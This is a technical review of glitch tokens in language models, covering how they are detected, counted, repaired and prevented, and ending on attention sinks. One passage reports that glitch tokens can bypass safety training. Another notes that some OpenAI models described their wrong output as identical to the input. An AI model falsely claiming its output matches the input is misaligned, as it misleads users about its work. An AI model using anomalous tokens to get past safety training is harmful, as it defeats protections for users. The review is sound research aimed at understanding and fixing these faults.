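Land and Bartolo checked their method on OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public. The indicators correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in that data, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. They also ran the prompt test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191. Testing only the top 2%, or 993 tokens, caught 175 of these (92%), whereas a random 2% would have contained about four. The choice of indicator hardly matters for OLMo, since testing with each of five versions confirmed between 175 and 179 tokens.

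The 2% limit is probably too low for some other models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed the prompt test, so some tokens beyond the limit would probably fail too.

In the models they tested, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens. For Llama 3 8B, they confirmed 556 of 2,540 candidates, or 0.43% of the vocabulary. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B has only 800, although the two models share a tokenizer, so a count for one model may not hold for another.

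The norm indicator also depends on how developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and its input norms did not help identify glitch tokens. Cosine distance avoids this problem but needs reference tokens, which someone has to pick by hand unless the developers added them before training. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of multilingual tokenizers, trained small models with dummy tokens that never occurred in the text and averaged the dummies' embeddings. Of the two tokenizers it compared, the one that allowed tokens spanning several words had far fewer tokens close to this average. The study did not count confirmed failures, so this is evidence about the tokens' training rather than the models' behaviour.

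The prompt test can also wrongly flag a token that the model has been trained on. A model constantly reads the marker that opens every text but never has to write it. Jamba, a model from AI21, gives its start marker a probability of about one in a hundred million, although the marker's embedding shows clear signs of training.

### Searching for tokens that confuse the model

#### GlitchHunter

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a much broader definition, which the GlitchPatch study later adopted. They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and they found 7,895 across seven models. In their two-dimensional map of Llama-2-7b-chat's embeddings, most of the glitch tokens lay close together.

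Their search program, GlitchHunter, makes use of this clustering:

1. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in embedding space.
2. An algorithm divides the resulting network into dense clusters.
3. The program tests a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster and keeps the clusters in which it finds glitch tokens.
4. It builds a new network from the tokens that are left and repeats the process until nothing more drops out.

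On eight open models, GlitchHunter's search took between 41 and 124 minutes, averaging about 83, while testing every token took about six hours per model. On average, 99.4% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens by the researchers' definition, but it found only 63.2% of the glitch tokens in the vocabulary. It can easily miss a glitch token far from the others, because it may discard that token's cluster after testing only a small sample of it.

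#### GlitchMiner

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for uncertainty instead of position. They ask a model to repeat a token and write the beginning of the answer for it, up to the opening quotation mark. The next token should then be the one in the request. If $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to each token $v$ at that point, its uncertainty about token $t$ is the entropy

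$$H(t)=-\sum_{v}p(v)\ln p(v)$$

If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and the entropy rises further as more tokens become plausible.

Computing $H$ for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner computes it exactly for one token $s$, along with its gradient, which describes how the entropy would change if the embedding $e_s$ moved slightly. This gives an estimate for any other token:

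$$\hat H(t)=H(s)+\nabla H(s)\cdot(e_t-e_s)$$

The estimate is reliable only for small distances, so the program searches only the 32 nearest neighbours of $s$. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats the process from there. Wu and colleagues count a token as a glitch token only if the model's top prediction is wrong for all three wordings of a request to repeat it.

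They compared three methods by how many glitch tokens each found among the first 2,000 tokens it tested:

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner finds about 11% more glitch tokens on average than Land and Bartolo's ranking. The difference is large for Llama 2 and Mistral, but the ranking finds slightly more on Qwen2.5 and led on Llama 3.1 after the first 1,000 tokens, by 664 to 568. Reading norms requires no search, so it remains a sensible first step. GlitchHunter did poorly partly because the definition changed, since many of the tokens it looks for fail only at spelling or counting.

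An entropy-based search can also miss glitch tokens, because a model can be confidently wrong, as ChatGPT seemed to be about " SolidGoldMagikarp". If a model assigns 99% of the probability to such a wrong answer, the entropy is low and the search isn't steered toward that token. But glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models, so this probably affects individual tokens rather than the method as a whole.

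#### GlitchProber and GlitchQuiz

Zhang and colleagues built a detector, GlitchProber, that uses the differences in attention and feed-forward values described above. They test a sample of the vocabulary, compress the recorded values to a few numbers per token, and train a classifier to separate glitch tokens from normal ones. The classifier then screens the rest of the vocabulary. This takes about 40% less time than earlier methods, but unlike the other shortcuts, it needs labelled examples from each model.

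*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes GlitchQuiz, a detector that again tests repetition, spelling and length, but with more varied wording. For the later GlitchPatch study, some of the same researchers ran the three tasks on every token of ten models without shortcuts, which requires 384,768 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B alone. The share of tokens that failed at least one task ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B.

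The USENIX paper also reports that glitch tokens can bypass safety training, even in models with other tokenizers. Under-training alone doesn't easily explain the effect across tokenizers, because another tokenizer would usually split the string into different tokens. The unusual text itself may be part of the cause.

### Why the counts differ so much

Four of these studies include a version of Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo tested the base model, and the others tested the chat model:

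| Study | What counts as a failure | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | probability below 1% in all three prompts; only the top 2% tested | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wu and colleagues | wrong first choice with all three wordings; only 2,000 tokens tested | 532 | 1.7% |
| Li and colleagues | any of three tasks | about 2,300 | 7.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues (GlitchProber) | repetition | 6,425 | 20% |

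The figure for Li and colleagues is calculated from the number of glitch tokens their program found and the share of the total that number represented. Surprisingly, GlitchProber's repetition test catches more tokens than three tasks together. The wording of the prompts is a likely reason. Li and colleagues began the model's answer for it with a phrase such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string:", which makes a chat model much less likely to stray from the task.

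The gap is just as wide in newer models. Land and Bartolo confirm 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues count 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The spelling and length tasks seem the obvious explanation, but the sensitivity analysis in the GlitchPatch study shows that they account for only a small part of it:

| Failure in Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
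|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Repetition or spelling | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Any of the three tasks | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Without the spelling and length tests, the count falls by almost half, but it is still 21 times as high as Land and Bartolo's. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from how each study tests repetition. Tang and colleagues require the reply to match the token byte for byte, so a model fails if it completes "bsite" to "website", and presumably also if it drops the space at the start of a token. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop this space, and varied their prompts to allow for it. They also exclude partial characters, which the GlitchPatch study includes, and they tested only 2,540 tokens, so they could not have confirmed more than that.

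#### Does a spelling mistake make a glitch token?

Tang and colleagues defend the length task by noting that models pass it on at least 80% of each vocabulary. They argue that models that couldn't count would fail on far more tokens. The researchers also tested 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models in more practical tasks: answering questions about a name, copying text exactly and completing a name in program code. The models failed at least one of these tasks on 70.7% of the tokens. Models would fail some of these tasks on normal tokens too, but the result suggests that many of the tokens they fail on in the quiz also cause problems elsewhere.

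However, many of the errors that Li and colleagues list involve ordinary words. GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy", and Llama 2 counted seven letters in "Bitmap". GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word, and they recorded the refusal as a glitch symptom too, even though the model had evidently understood the word.

Their own frequency counts are a bigger problem for the broad definition. On average, glitch tokens made up more than 2% of all tokens in three collections of chat and instruction data, and 6.68% for the model Vicuna-13b on one of the collections. Under-trained tokens are rare in training text, and there is little reason for them to be this common in ordinary chats. So most of these occurrences must be familiar tokens that a model can use but not spell or count.

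A comparison of the two Llama 3.1 models supports this. The 70B model has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but is almost nine times as large. It fails to repeat 10,049 tokens, only 14% fewer than the smaller model. The number of tokens on which the model fails only the length task drops 56%, from 5,447 to 2,390. Counting letters evidently improves with general ability, while repetition depends much more on the particular token.

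A model's failure to spell a token or count its letters is weak evidence that the token is under-trained. Failure to repeat the token is better evidence, particularly if it happens with several prompts. Land and Bartolo's count is probably too low, but it is more useful than the broader counts to a developer who wants to clean up a vocabulary. The broader counts are more relevant to someone whose product has to copy product codes or usernames exactly.

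### Models without public weights

Researchers can't measure norms or gradients if a company doesn't publish its model, but the tokenizer is often public. The vocabularies of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 are based on the tokenizer OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Land and Bartolo could find under-trained tokens in the open models and try the same strings on OpenAI's models.

One way to test candidate tokens is to ask a model to reformat a list of passwords in Python, one per line, without changing any of them. A model has few legitimate reasons to alter a password, so this test produces fewer false alarms than simply asking it to repeat a string. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of the tokens wrong. Some then described their wrong output as identical to the input, and others started repeating text.

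For Claude 2, Land and Bartolo had a public tokenizer but no related open model. They looked for long tokens that are part of longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum", because these are probably leftovers from merging. Some caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

The method can also give clues to a model's origins. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits other evidence that Mistral built it from a Llama 2 model.

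Routine security tests use a simpler version. The vulnerability scanner garak prompts a model to repeat a fixed list of known glitch tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". Many of these strings come from GPT-2's vocabulary. A model with a different vocabulary will usually split them into harmless pieces, so passing this test is weak evidence that it has no glitch tokens of its own.

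#### What gpt-oss reveals about GPT-5

OpenAI's gpt-oss models made the shared-tokenizer approach possible for GPT-5, because they have public weights and essentially the same vocabulary that OpenAI's chat models have used since GPT-4o. About 936 rows of the gpt-oss input table have very low norms, close to 2. Almost all of these rows belong to reserved special tokens, and a few belong to single bytes, including F5 to FF, which UTF-8 never uses. One would expect such low norms for tokens that never occurred in training.

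The non-English tokens with the highest norms include many Chinese phrases from gambling, lottery and adult websites. If these tokens had never appeared in training, weight decay should have shrunk their norms, as it did for the reserved tokens. It is unclear why their norms are higher than those of normal tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where clusters of objectionable vocabulary leave a strong trace in the output table. It attributes this to the words appearing too often in training, rather than too rarely as glitch tokens do, so a strange vocabulary entry is not necessarily under-trained.

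GPT-5 malfunctions on some of the shared tokens. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The wrong answer is close in meaning to the right one, so GPT-5 probably had some training on the token, as with " petertodd" and "fortawesome".

Other tokens gave clues about GPT-5's training data. GPT-5 correctly identified one sexually explicit token as a Chinese phrase about watching something. In a larger test, GPT-5 and other OpenAI models had four attempts to translate each of the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and name its language. They recognised some tokens consistently and others never. Claude 4 got all of them right, which shows that the phrases themselves are not hard to understand.

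A model can hardly know the meaning of a single token it has never seen, so the correct answers are good evidence that GPT-5's training text included phrases from adult websites. The wrong answers are weaker evidence that a phrase was absent, because a model can see a token a few times without learning what it means. The phrases that the models recognised also tended to have more search hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.45). GitHub might be the source, or these phrases could be more common across the whole web.

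The norms come from gpt-oss and served only to pick the tokens. The conclusions about GPT-5 rest on its answers.

#### Can norms show how often a model saw a token?

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, tried to turn norms into actual frequencies for the 256 single-byte tokens, which a tokenizer uses when a character has no token of its own. They first ran 540 MB of public text in 33 languages through the tokenizers of several open models and counted the byte tokens. The true training mix is secret, so they weighted the counts by several plausible mixes.

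The researchers then estimated the same frequencies from the weights. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 padding rows that no text can select, and their typical norm of 0.23 shows what to expect for a token never seen in training. The median norm of ordinary tokens is 0.93. To estimate how often a byte appeared in training, they found all ordinary tokens with nearly the same norm as the byte and took the median of those tokens' frequencies in the public text.

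In all four models examined, the same 13 bytes had norms far below those of trained tokens, and these are exactly the 13 that valid UTF-8 never contains. Rare bytes that never occurred in the 540 MB sample still had norms in the normal range, so the weights are a more sensitive test of whether a token was seen in training than a sample of that size.

Estimating frequencies from the norms worked less well. For the non-English bytes in Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate was about 5 occurrences per million tokens, compared with 20 in the public text. The two estimates were almost the same for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, but the norm-based estimates for Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B were 50 to 60 times too low.

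Norms rise with token frequency only up to a point. In three of the four models, the norms of the most common tokens fall again, so a medium norm can belong to either a fairly rare token or a very common one. The turning point differs even between the two Qwen models, which share a vocabulary. Norms can therefore identify tokens that a model has never seen, but using them to estimate frequency requires separate calibration for each model.

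## Can glitch tokens be repaired or prevented?

One way to repair glitch tokens is to train the model on correct answers for them, but this can damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues, who built the detector GlitchProber, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 examples of correct repetition. Its score on a programming test fell from 12.9% to 0.9%, and its score on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. Their training may have been unusually harsh, because when Fan, Li and Li (2026) fine-tuned the same model in *GlitchCleaner*, its MMLU score fell by only about four points.

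Researchers have therefore looked for narrower repairs. Three act inside the model, on its activations, its embeddings or a small set of added weights. A fourth changes the token numbers before they reach the model.

### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber repairs glitch tokens as well as finding them. It corrects activations, the values that feed-forward neurons compute while the model runs. In layers 19 to 28 of Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons that are above 1 for more than 99% of a sample of normal tokens, and for neurons that are never above 1 for any of them. When a known glitch token comes up, the program raises the first group and damps the second:

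$$a_i'=a_i+\beta\ \ \text{(usually active)},\qquad a_i'=\frac{a_i}{\alpha}\ \ \text{(usually quiet)}$$

In a simplified version, $\beta$ is 1.5 and $\alpha$ is 4 for every model. A usually active neuron that reaches only 0.4 is then raised to 1.9, and a usually quiet one that jumps to 6 is lowered to 1.5. The full version calculates both constants from the average differences between glitch and normal tokens. It repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models, compared with 36.79% for the simplified version.

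GlitchProber applies the same constants to every glitch token in a model. This can make the activations look more normal, but it adds no information about which string each token stands for. That may be why half the tokens still fail. When Fan and colleagues tested the correction on Yi-6B-Chat, it also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40.71 to 11.22, though the losses in most other models were small.

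GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in their USENIX Security paper, changes the embedding table and needs no training. It mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of up to ten normal neighbours, tries different proportions and keeps a mixture only if the model's behaviour improves. The edit happens once, so it doesn't slow the model down. Its weakness is probably that the neighbouring tokens stand for other strings, so a mixture can resemble a normal embedding without containing the information the model needs to spell the glitch token. If the model uses one table for input and output, the edit also changes how it predicts the token.

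GlitchCleaner keeps the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a large matrix $W$ as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\lambda\,\frac{s}{r}\,AB$$

Here $r$ is the number of columns in $A$ and rows in $B$, and $s$ is a scaling factor. Fan and colleagues set both to 4. A feed-forward matrix in Llama 2 7B has about 45 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 60,000. The researchers add such a branch to two matrices in each of the later layers and train the branches on requests to repeat glitch tokens, paired with the correct answers.

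The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so most prompts go through the original model. When the gate is 1, the branch affects the whole prompt, including its ordinary words. Benchmark scores changed little across five models. The average GSM8K score fell from 31.43 to 31.04, and the average MMLU score rose from 50.77 to 51.06.

### Why deleting a merge rule backfires

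Many companies run tested, fixed versions of models and don't want to change the models' internals. They could instead delete the merge rule in the tokenizer that creates each glitch token, so that the model receives the string as smaller tokens.

In the toy text from the first section, if "new" is a glitch token, deleting the rule ne + w removes it, and "news" changes from new + s to ne + w + s. However, "ne" is also a leftover and may be no better. Deleting the rule also prevents new + est from applying, so "newest", a common token, becomes ne + w + est.

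In their GlitchPatch study, Tang and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3.8-27B. The glitch token "rastructure" is a step on the way to "Infrastructure", a normal token. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the test on it. The researchers deleted the rules for all glitch tokens in two models and tested the whole vocabulary again. The approximate counts below follow from their percentages:

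| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before | 22,026 (17.17% of vocabulary) | 29,451 (11.86%) |
| Glitch tokens fixed | 8,110 (36.82% of them) | 12,000 (40.73%) |
| Normal tokens broken | 10,340 (9.73% of them) | 14,180 (6.48%) |
| Glitch tokens after | 24,250 (18.91% of vocabulary) | 31,640 (12.74%) |

Deletion fixes more than a third of the glitch tokens, but there are five to seven times as many normal tokens, so breaking even a small share of them outweighs the gain. Also deleting the rules for a token's parts raised the share of fixed glitch tokens to 44.23% in Qwen but lowered it to 33.14% in Llama, and it broke more normal tokens in both models.

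*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes a safer way to shrink a vocabulary, which removes only tokens that are not used to build longer ones. The method cannot remove "rastructure" while "Infrastructure" is still in the vocabulary, because the tokenizer needs "rastructure" to build it.

### Replacing the token before it reaches the model

GlitchPatch runs after the tokenizer, so the tokenizer still forms "Infrastructure" as usual. If "rastructure" remains as a separate token, GlitchPatch replaces its ID with the IDs of normal tokens that spell the same string. It doesn't change the tokenizer or the model.

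Tang and colleagues prepare a table of replacements in advance. For each glitch token:

1. The program maps out the ways to build the string from normal tokens, including splits that BPE would never produce. A split may add up to eight tokens.
2. It ranks them by how often the model fails on each part and on each pair of neighbouring parts, and keeps the best eight.
3. It puts each remaining split into complete prompts. The split must pass one test each of repetition, spelling and length, and twelve more prompts determine its utility.
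4. The split with the highest utility must pass four new prompts. If it fails, the original token stays, and the program does not try the runner-up.

With the default settings, the utility of a split is

$$U=\frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12}-2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+}-0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

$N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of prompts that the model failed with the original token but passes with the split. $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number it passed before but now fails, $m_+$ is the number it passed before, and $\Delta$ is the number of added tokens. The program accepts a split only if $U$ is above 0.05.

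Suppose a model passes six of the twelve prompts with the original token. One split fixes five of the six failures, causes no new ones and adds one token, so its utility is 0.417 − 0 − 0.0025 = 0.41. Another split fixes all six failures but causes one new failure and adds two tokens, so its utility is 0.5 − 0.333 − 0.005 = 0.16. The program picks the first split because a new failure subtracts four times as much utility as a repair adds.

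Much of GlitchPatch's success comes from having many ways to split a token. In Qwen3.8-27B, it fixed 87.50% of glitch tokens, but only 73.82% when it was limited to pieces from BPE's own merge history. Spelling out every token in single bytes fixed about half, even with no limit on length.

### How well the repairs work

Tang and colleagues compared all four methods on ten models, using eight A100 graphics processors:

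| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, all models | Preparation per model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch reduced the average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. It fixed between 80.50% and 91.04% of these tokens, depending on the model. Requests that contain a replaceable token take 0.3% to 0.7% longer, assuming they make up one request in ten.

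GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because its replacement table lists only glitch tokens, so normal tokens reach the model unchanged. An answer can still change if the prompt also contains a glitch token. GlitchPatch made replacements in 489 questions from four general benchmarks, which corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong.

#### Why GlitchCleaner has two very different scores

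Fan and colleagues reported that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens on average, well above the 70.73% in Tang and colleagues' comparison. The choice of models explains little of this gap, which is even wider for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model both groups tested (95.09% against 68.07%). Tang and colleagues' broader definition of a glitch token is not the main reason either, because GlitchCleaner still repaired just 68.3% when they counted only failures of repetition.

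The test itself is a more likely explanation. Fan and colleagues trained the added weights on the same repetition prompt they had used to find the glitch tokens, then checked whether the model could answer it, so their score mainly measures how well the model learned its training examples. They also left out unreachable tokens and partial characters, but in Llama 2 this removed only 229 of 32,000 tokens.

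Tang and colleagues also had to set up the competing methods themselves and may not have found the best settings. GlitchProber, too, did much worse in their tests than originally reported, although they used different models. When GlitchCleaner's gate is closed, it should leave normal tokens exactly as they were, yet 713 of them stopped passing. The team's version of GlitchCleaner may not match the original, or some words in the test prompts may have been on the list of glitch tokens and opened the gate.

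#### Results on practical tasks

The comparison also favours GlitchPatch in one respect, since the program chooses its splits with the same three kinds of task that produce the final score, although the wording differs. The three practical tasks from the earlier discussion of definitions are a fairer test, because Tang and colleagues picked the tokens for them at random, whether or not any method could repair them. These are the averages for five models:

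| Task | Original model | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a name | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence exactly | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Completing a name in program code | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

GlitchPatch helps most here as well, but about a third of the answers are still wrong. Some of these are probably ordinary mistakes, since a model can miscopy a long sentence or lack information about an obscure name even when the input has no glitch tokens. Glitch tokens can also make unsafe output more likely, and all four repairs reduced this effect to some extent.

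#### What resists repair

In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 glitch tokens (5%) have no alternative split. These are mostly single bytes and other short units that the tokenizer can't divide further, or can't rebuild from normal tokens. Another 7.5% have possible splits, but repair still fails, usually because none of the splits improves the results enough. Repair works most often for tokens with more than 50 possible splits, succeeding 98.7% of the time.

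The table lists single tokens, so it would miss the pairs of common tokens that fail only when they appear together. It also cannot help when a model has to write a string that is not in the prompt, because there is no input token to replace.

A table is valid for only one version of a model. After fine-tuning or a change to the vocabulary, the developer has to find the glitch tokens again and rebuild the table, which takes 0.4 to 2.1 hours for the models in the study. The method works on token numbers, so people who use a model through a text-only service can't apply it. Tang and colleagues reported the problem to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that any of them uses one of these four repairs.

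### Preventing glitch tokens in the vocabulary

#### Matching the data and checking early

The most direct way to prevent glitch tokens is to train the tokenizer and the model on the same text, processed in the same way. EleutherAI did this for GPT-NeoX, which has very few under-trained tokens. It also did this for Pythia, a smaller model with the same tokenizer and training text, in which 14 of 993 suspicious tokens were under-trained. OLMo v1.7, which used this tokenizer but different training text, had 178 under-trained tokens.

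Matching the data takes little computing power but makes planning harder. The developer can't simply reuse an existing tokenizer and has to decide how to filter the text before building a new one. Major developers have not adopted this as a general rule. Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, for example, use borrowed vocabularies. Matching the data also doesn't remove leftover merge fragments.

Before the vocabulary becomes hard to change, developers can find many of the remaining problems by training a small model with the planned tokenizer and data, then looking for under-trained tokens. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, trained models with 100 million parameters for this kind of analysis, each on 15.7 billion tokens of text using two graphics processors. They also reserved three tokens that never occur in the text, which gives the cosine-distance method a reliable reference.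 Finding unreachable tokens takes even less computation, yet developers rarely make such checks.

#### Limiting what one source can contribute

Ordinary BPE ignores where a pair occurs, which is how the "lorem ipsum" tokens from a single file got into StarCoder2's vocabulary. Chizhov and colleagues developed Source-Attributed BPE to prevent such tokens in program code. Their best version chooses the pair with the highest value of

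$$F\cdot\log R\cdot L$$

$F$ is the pair's frequency, $R$ is the number of code repositories (project folders) that contain it, and $L$ is the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs 10,000 times in one repository scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A pair that occurs 2,000 times across 100 repositories and five languages scores about 46,000 with natural logarithms. Ordinary BPE would merge the first pair earlier.

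The researchers built a 32,768-token vocabulary with each method, trained a small model with each vocabulary, and tested the 646 most suspicious tokens in each model. Of these, 640 were under-trained with ordinary BPE and 44 with the new method. The real difference may be larger, because almost every token tested in the BPE model was under-trained and there were probably more beyond the cut-off. Most of the 44 are unavoidable intermediate pieces in building common words, such as "trieve" in "retrieve".

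The improvement has almost no downside when the model is in use. The tokenizer encodes text in the usual way, and each token covers slightly more text, at 3.64 bytes instead of 3.62. But building the tokenizer requires a record of where each file came from. Some versions also reject any pair found in too few repositories, and with a minimum of 30, they ran out of pairs before the vocabulary was full.

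Chizhov and colleagues tested the method only on code and small models. For ordinary text, they suggest counting documents or books and leaving out the language factor, because it would penalise words that belong to only one human language. The method dates from April 2026, and no major developer is known to have adopted it.

### Splitting text at random during training

BPE-dropout addresses leftover fragments without changing the vocabulary. It skips some merges at random during training, so the same word is split in different ways. In the toy text, "newest" would sometimes be split into new + est, and the model would learn something about "new". The method can't help with a string missing from the training text, such as a username from a forum the developer filtered out.

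The evidence is about how well models cope with unusual splits, not how many glitch tokens they have. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found that fine-tuning a Llama model of about a billion parameters with BPE-dropout made it more reliable when text was split in unusual ways. That ability should also make replacements like GlitchPatch's work better, although the study did not test this.

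*Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) reports a drawback of this flexibility. With its normal vocabulary, a model trained with BPE-dropout was 1.40% worse than one trained without it. When the tokenizer could use only 2,048 tokens, which forces it to split text into smaller pieces, the dropout model was clearly better, needing 1.93 bits to predict each byte of text compared with 2.37 for the other model. *StochasTok* (2025) lists greater computing requirements as another drawback.

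Developers usually pretrain language models with fixed splits of text into tokens. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski, 2026) tested random splits in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Using them in both stages usually gave the best results, but the gains were largest when data was scarce, and the models were small and trained on about a gigabyte of text. This is weak evidence that random splits would help large models, which are trained on far more data.

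### Models that read bytes

The most thorough solution is to do without a learned vocabulary and have the model read text one byte at a time. A byte-level model has no tokens for usernames or leftover fragments that could be under-trained. A rare name can still be unfamiliar, but the model reads it as a sequence of common bytes. GPT-J's perfect score at copying nonsense strings suggests that unfamiliar strings made of common units are much less of a problem.

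The main drawback is longer sequences. With the code tokenizer described above, a token covers about 3.6 bytes on average. A simple byte-level model would need about 3.6 times as many positions for the same text and about 13 times as many attention weights, because their number grows with the square of the length. Many designs reduce this overhead by grouping bytes into patches before most of the computation.

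Studies disagree about whether such models can match ordinary ones. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) concludes from earlier work that they consistently train less efficiently and perform worse. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared two models with about 350 million parameters. The byte model was better at manipulating characters, the BPE model was better at recalling facts and scored higher on two multiple-choice tests, and the two tied on the other tasks.

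Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Byte Language Models*. With two additional techniques, their byte-level models consistently outperformed ordinary ones as model size increased. The techniques may explain some of the disagreement, so the result doesn't show that reading bytes is better in itself.

Nearly all leading models still use tokenizers that split text into words and parts of words. *Bolmo* (2025) argues that byte-level models have lagged because researchers usually train them from scratch, which takes a very large investment to match ordinary models. The paper instead converts existing models to read bytes, and the converted models came close to the best ordinary models of similar size. A developer could keep most of the original training this way, but the converted model needs further training and processes text differently, so this would not repair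 the existing model in place.

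## Why does the first token draw so much attention?

In most language models, later positions give the first token of a text a large share of their attention, even if it is a common word. This token is called an attention sink, and it usually has nothing to do with the word the model is predicting. The hidden state at a sink usually contains a few values thousands of times larger than the rest, which researchers call massive activations. Both are a normal part of how these models work. They matter for anomalous inputs because a long run of one repeated word can trigger the same mechanism at the wrong positions.

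### The sliding-window experiment

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after trying to make models handle very long text. As a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so the store grows with every token. An obvious way to limit it is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent tokens, say the last 1,024, and deletes the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

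The sliding window worked only until the first tokens dropped out of it. Xiao and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. They ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Tokens in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
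| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The opening words of a book can't help much with predicting text tens of thousands of tokens later, and line breaks carry even less information. The model evidently depended on having some tokens in the first positions, but it hardly mattered which tokens they were.

The damage varied a lot between models. On a longer test, losing the first tokens raised perplexity from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B, but from 9.59 to 3,359.95 in Llama 2 7B. Restoring one first token was enough for Falcon to recover fully, but Llama 2 7B needed four. Xiao and colleagues suspect Llama 2 needed more because its developers added start markers before cutting the training text into chunks, so most chunks began with a random token. When they trained a small model with the same extra token at the start of every sample, retaining that token alone kept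 its perplexity stable.

Several models from 2023 could process 4 million tokens without collapsing when they kept the first four tokens along with a window of recent ones. This does not give them a longer memory, because they still lose everything between those four tokens and the window.

### Why softmax invites a sink

Because attention weights sum to 1, a head with nothing to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere. Suppose a head reads 1,000 positions, of which the first scores 10 and the other 999 score 0. The first position then gets

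$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+999}=\frac{22{,}026}{23{,}025}\approx 0.96$$

When a head places 96% of its attention on the first position, the other positions share the remaining 4%. If the first position's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state, which is the best outcome when the head has no useful information to add.

The same example helps to explain the collapse. If every ordinary position has a value of 1 and the sink has a value of 0, the head adds 0.043. When the sliding window deletes the sink, the other scores are still 0, but each of these positions now gets a weight of 1/999, so the head adds 1, which is 23 times as much. In a real model, something similar happens in many heads at once.

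Measurements fit this picture. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token of a text has much shorter value vectors than other tokens in Llama 3 8B. Its keys are also shorter, which is surprising because a short key would normally get a low score. The score depends on direction as well:

$$q\cdot k=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta$$

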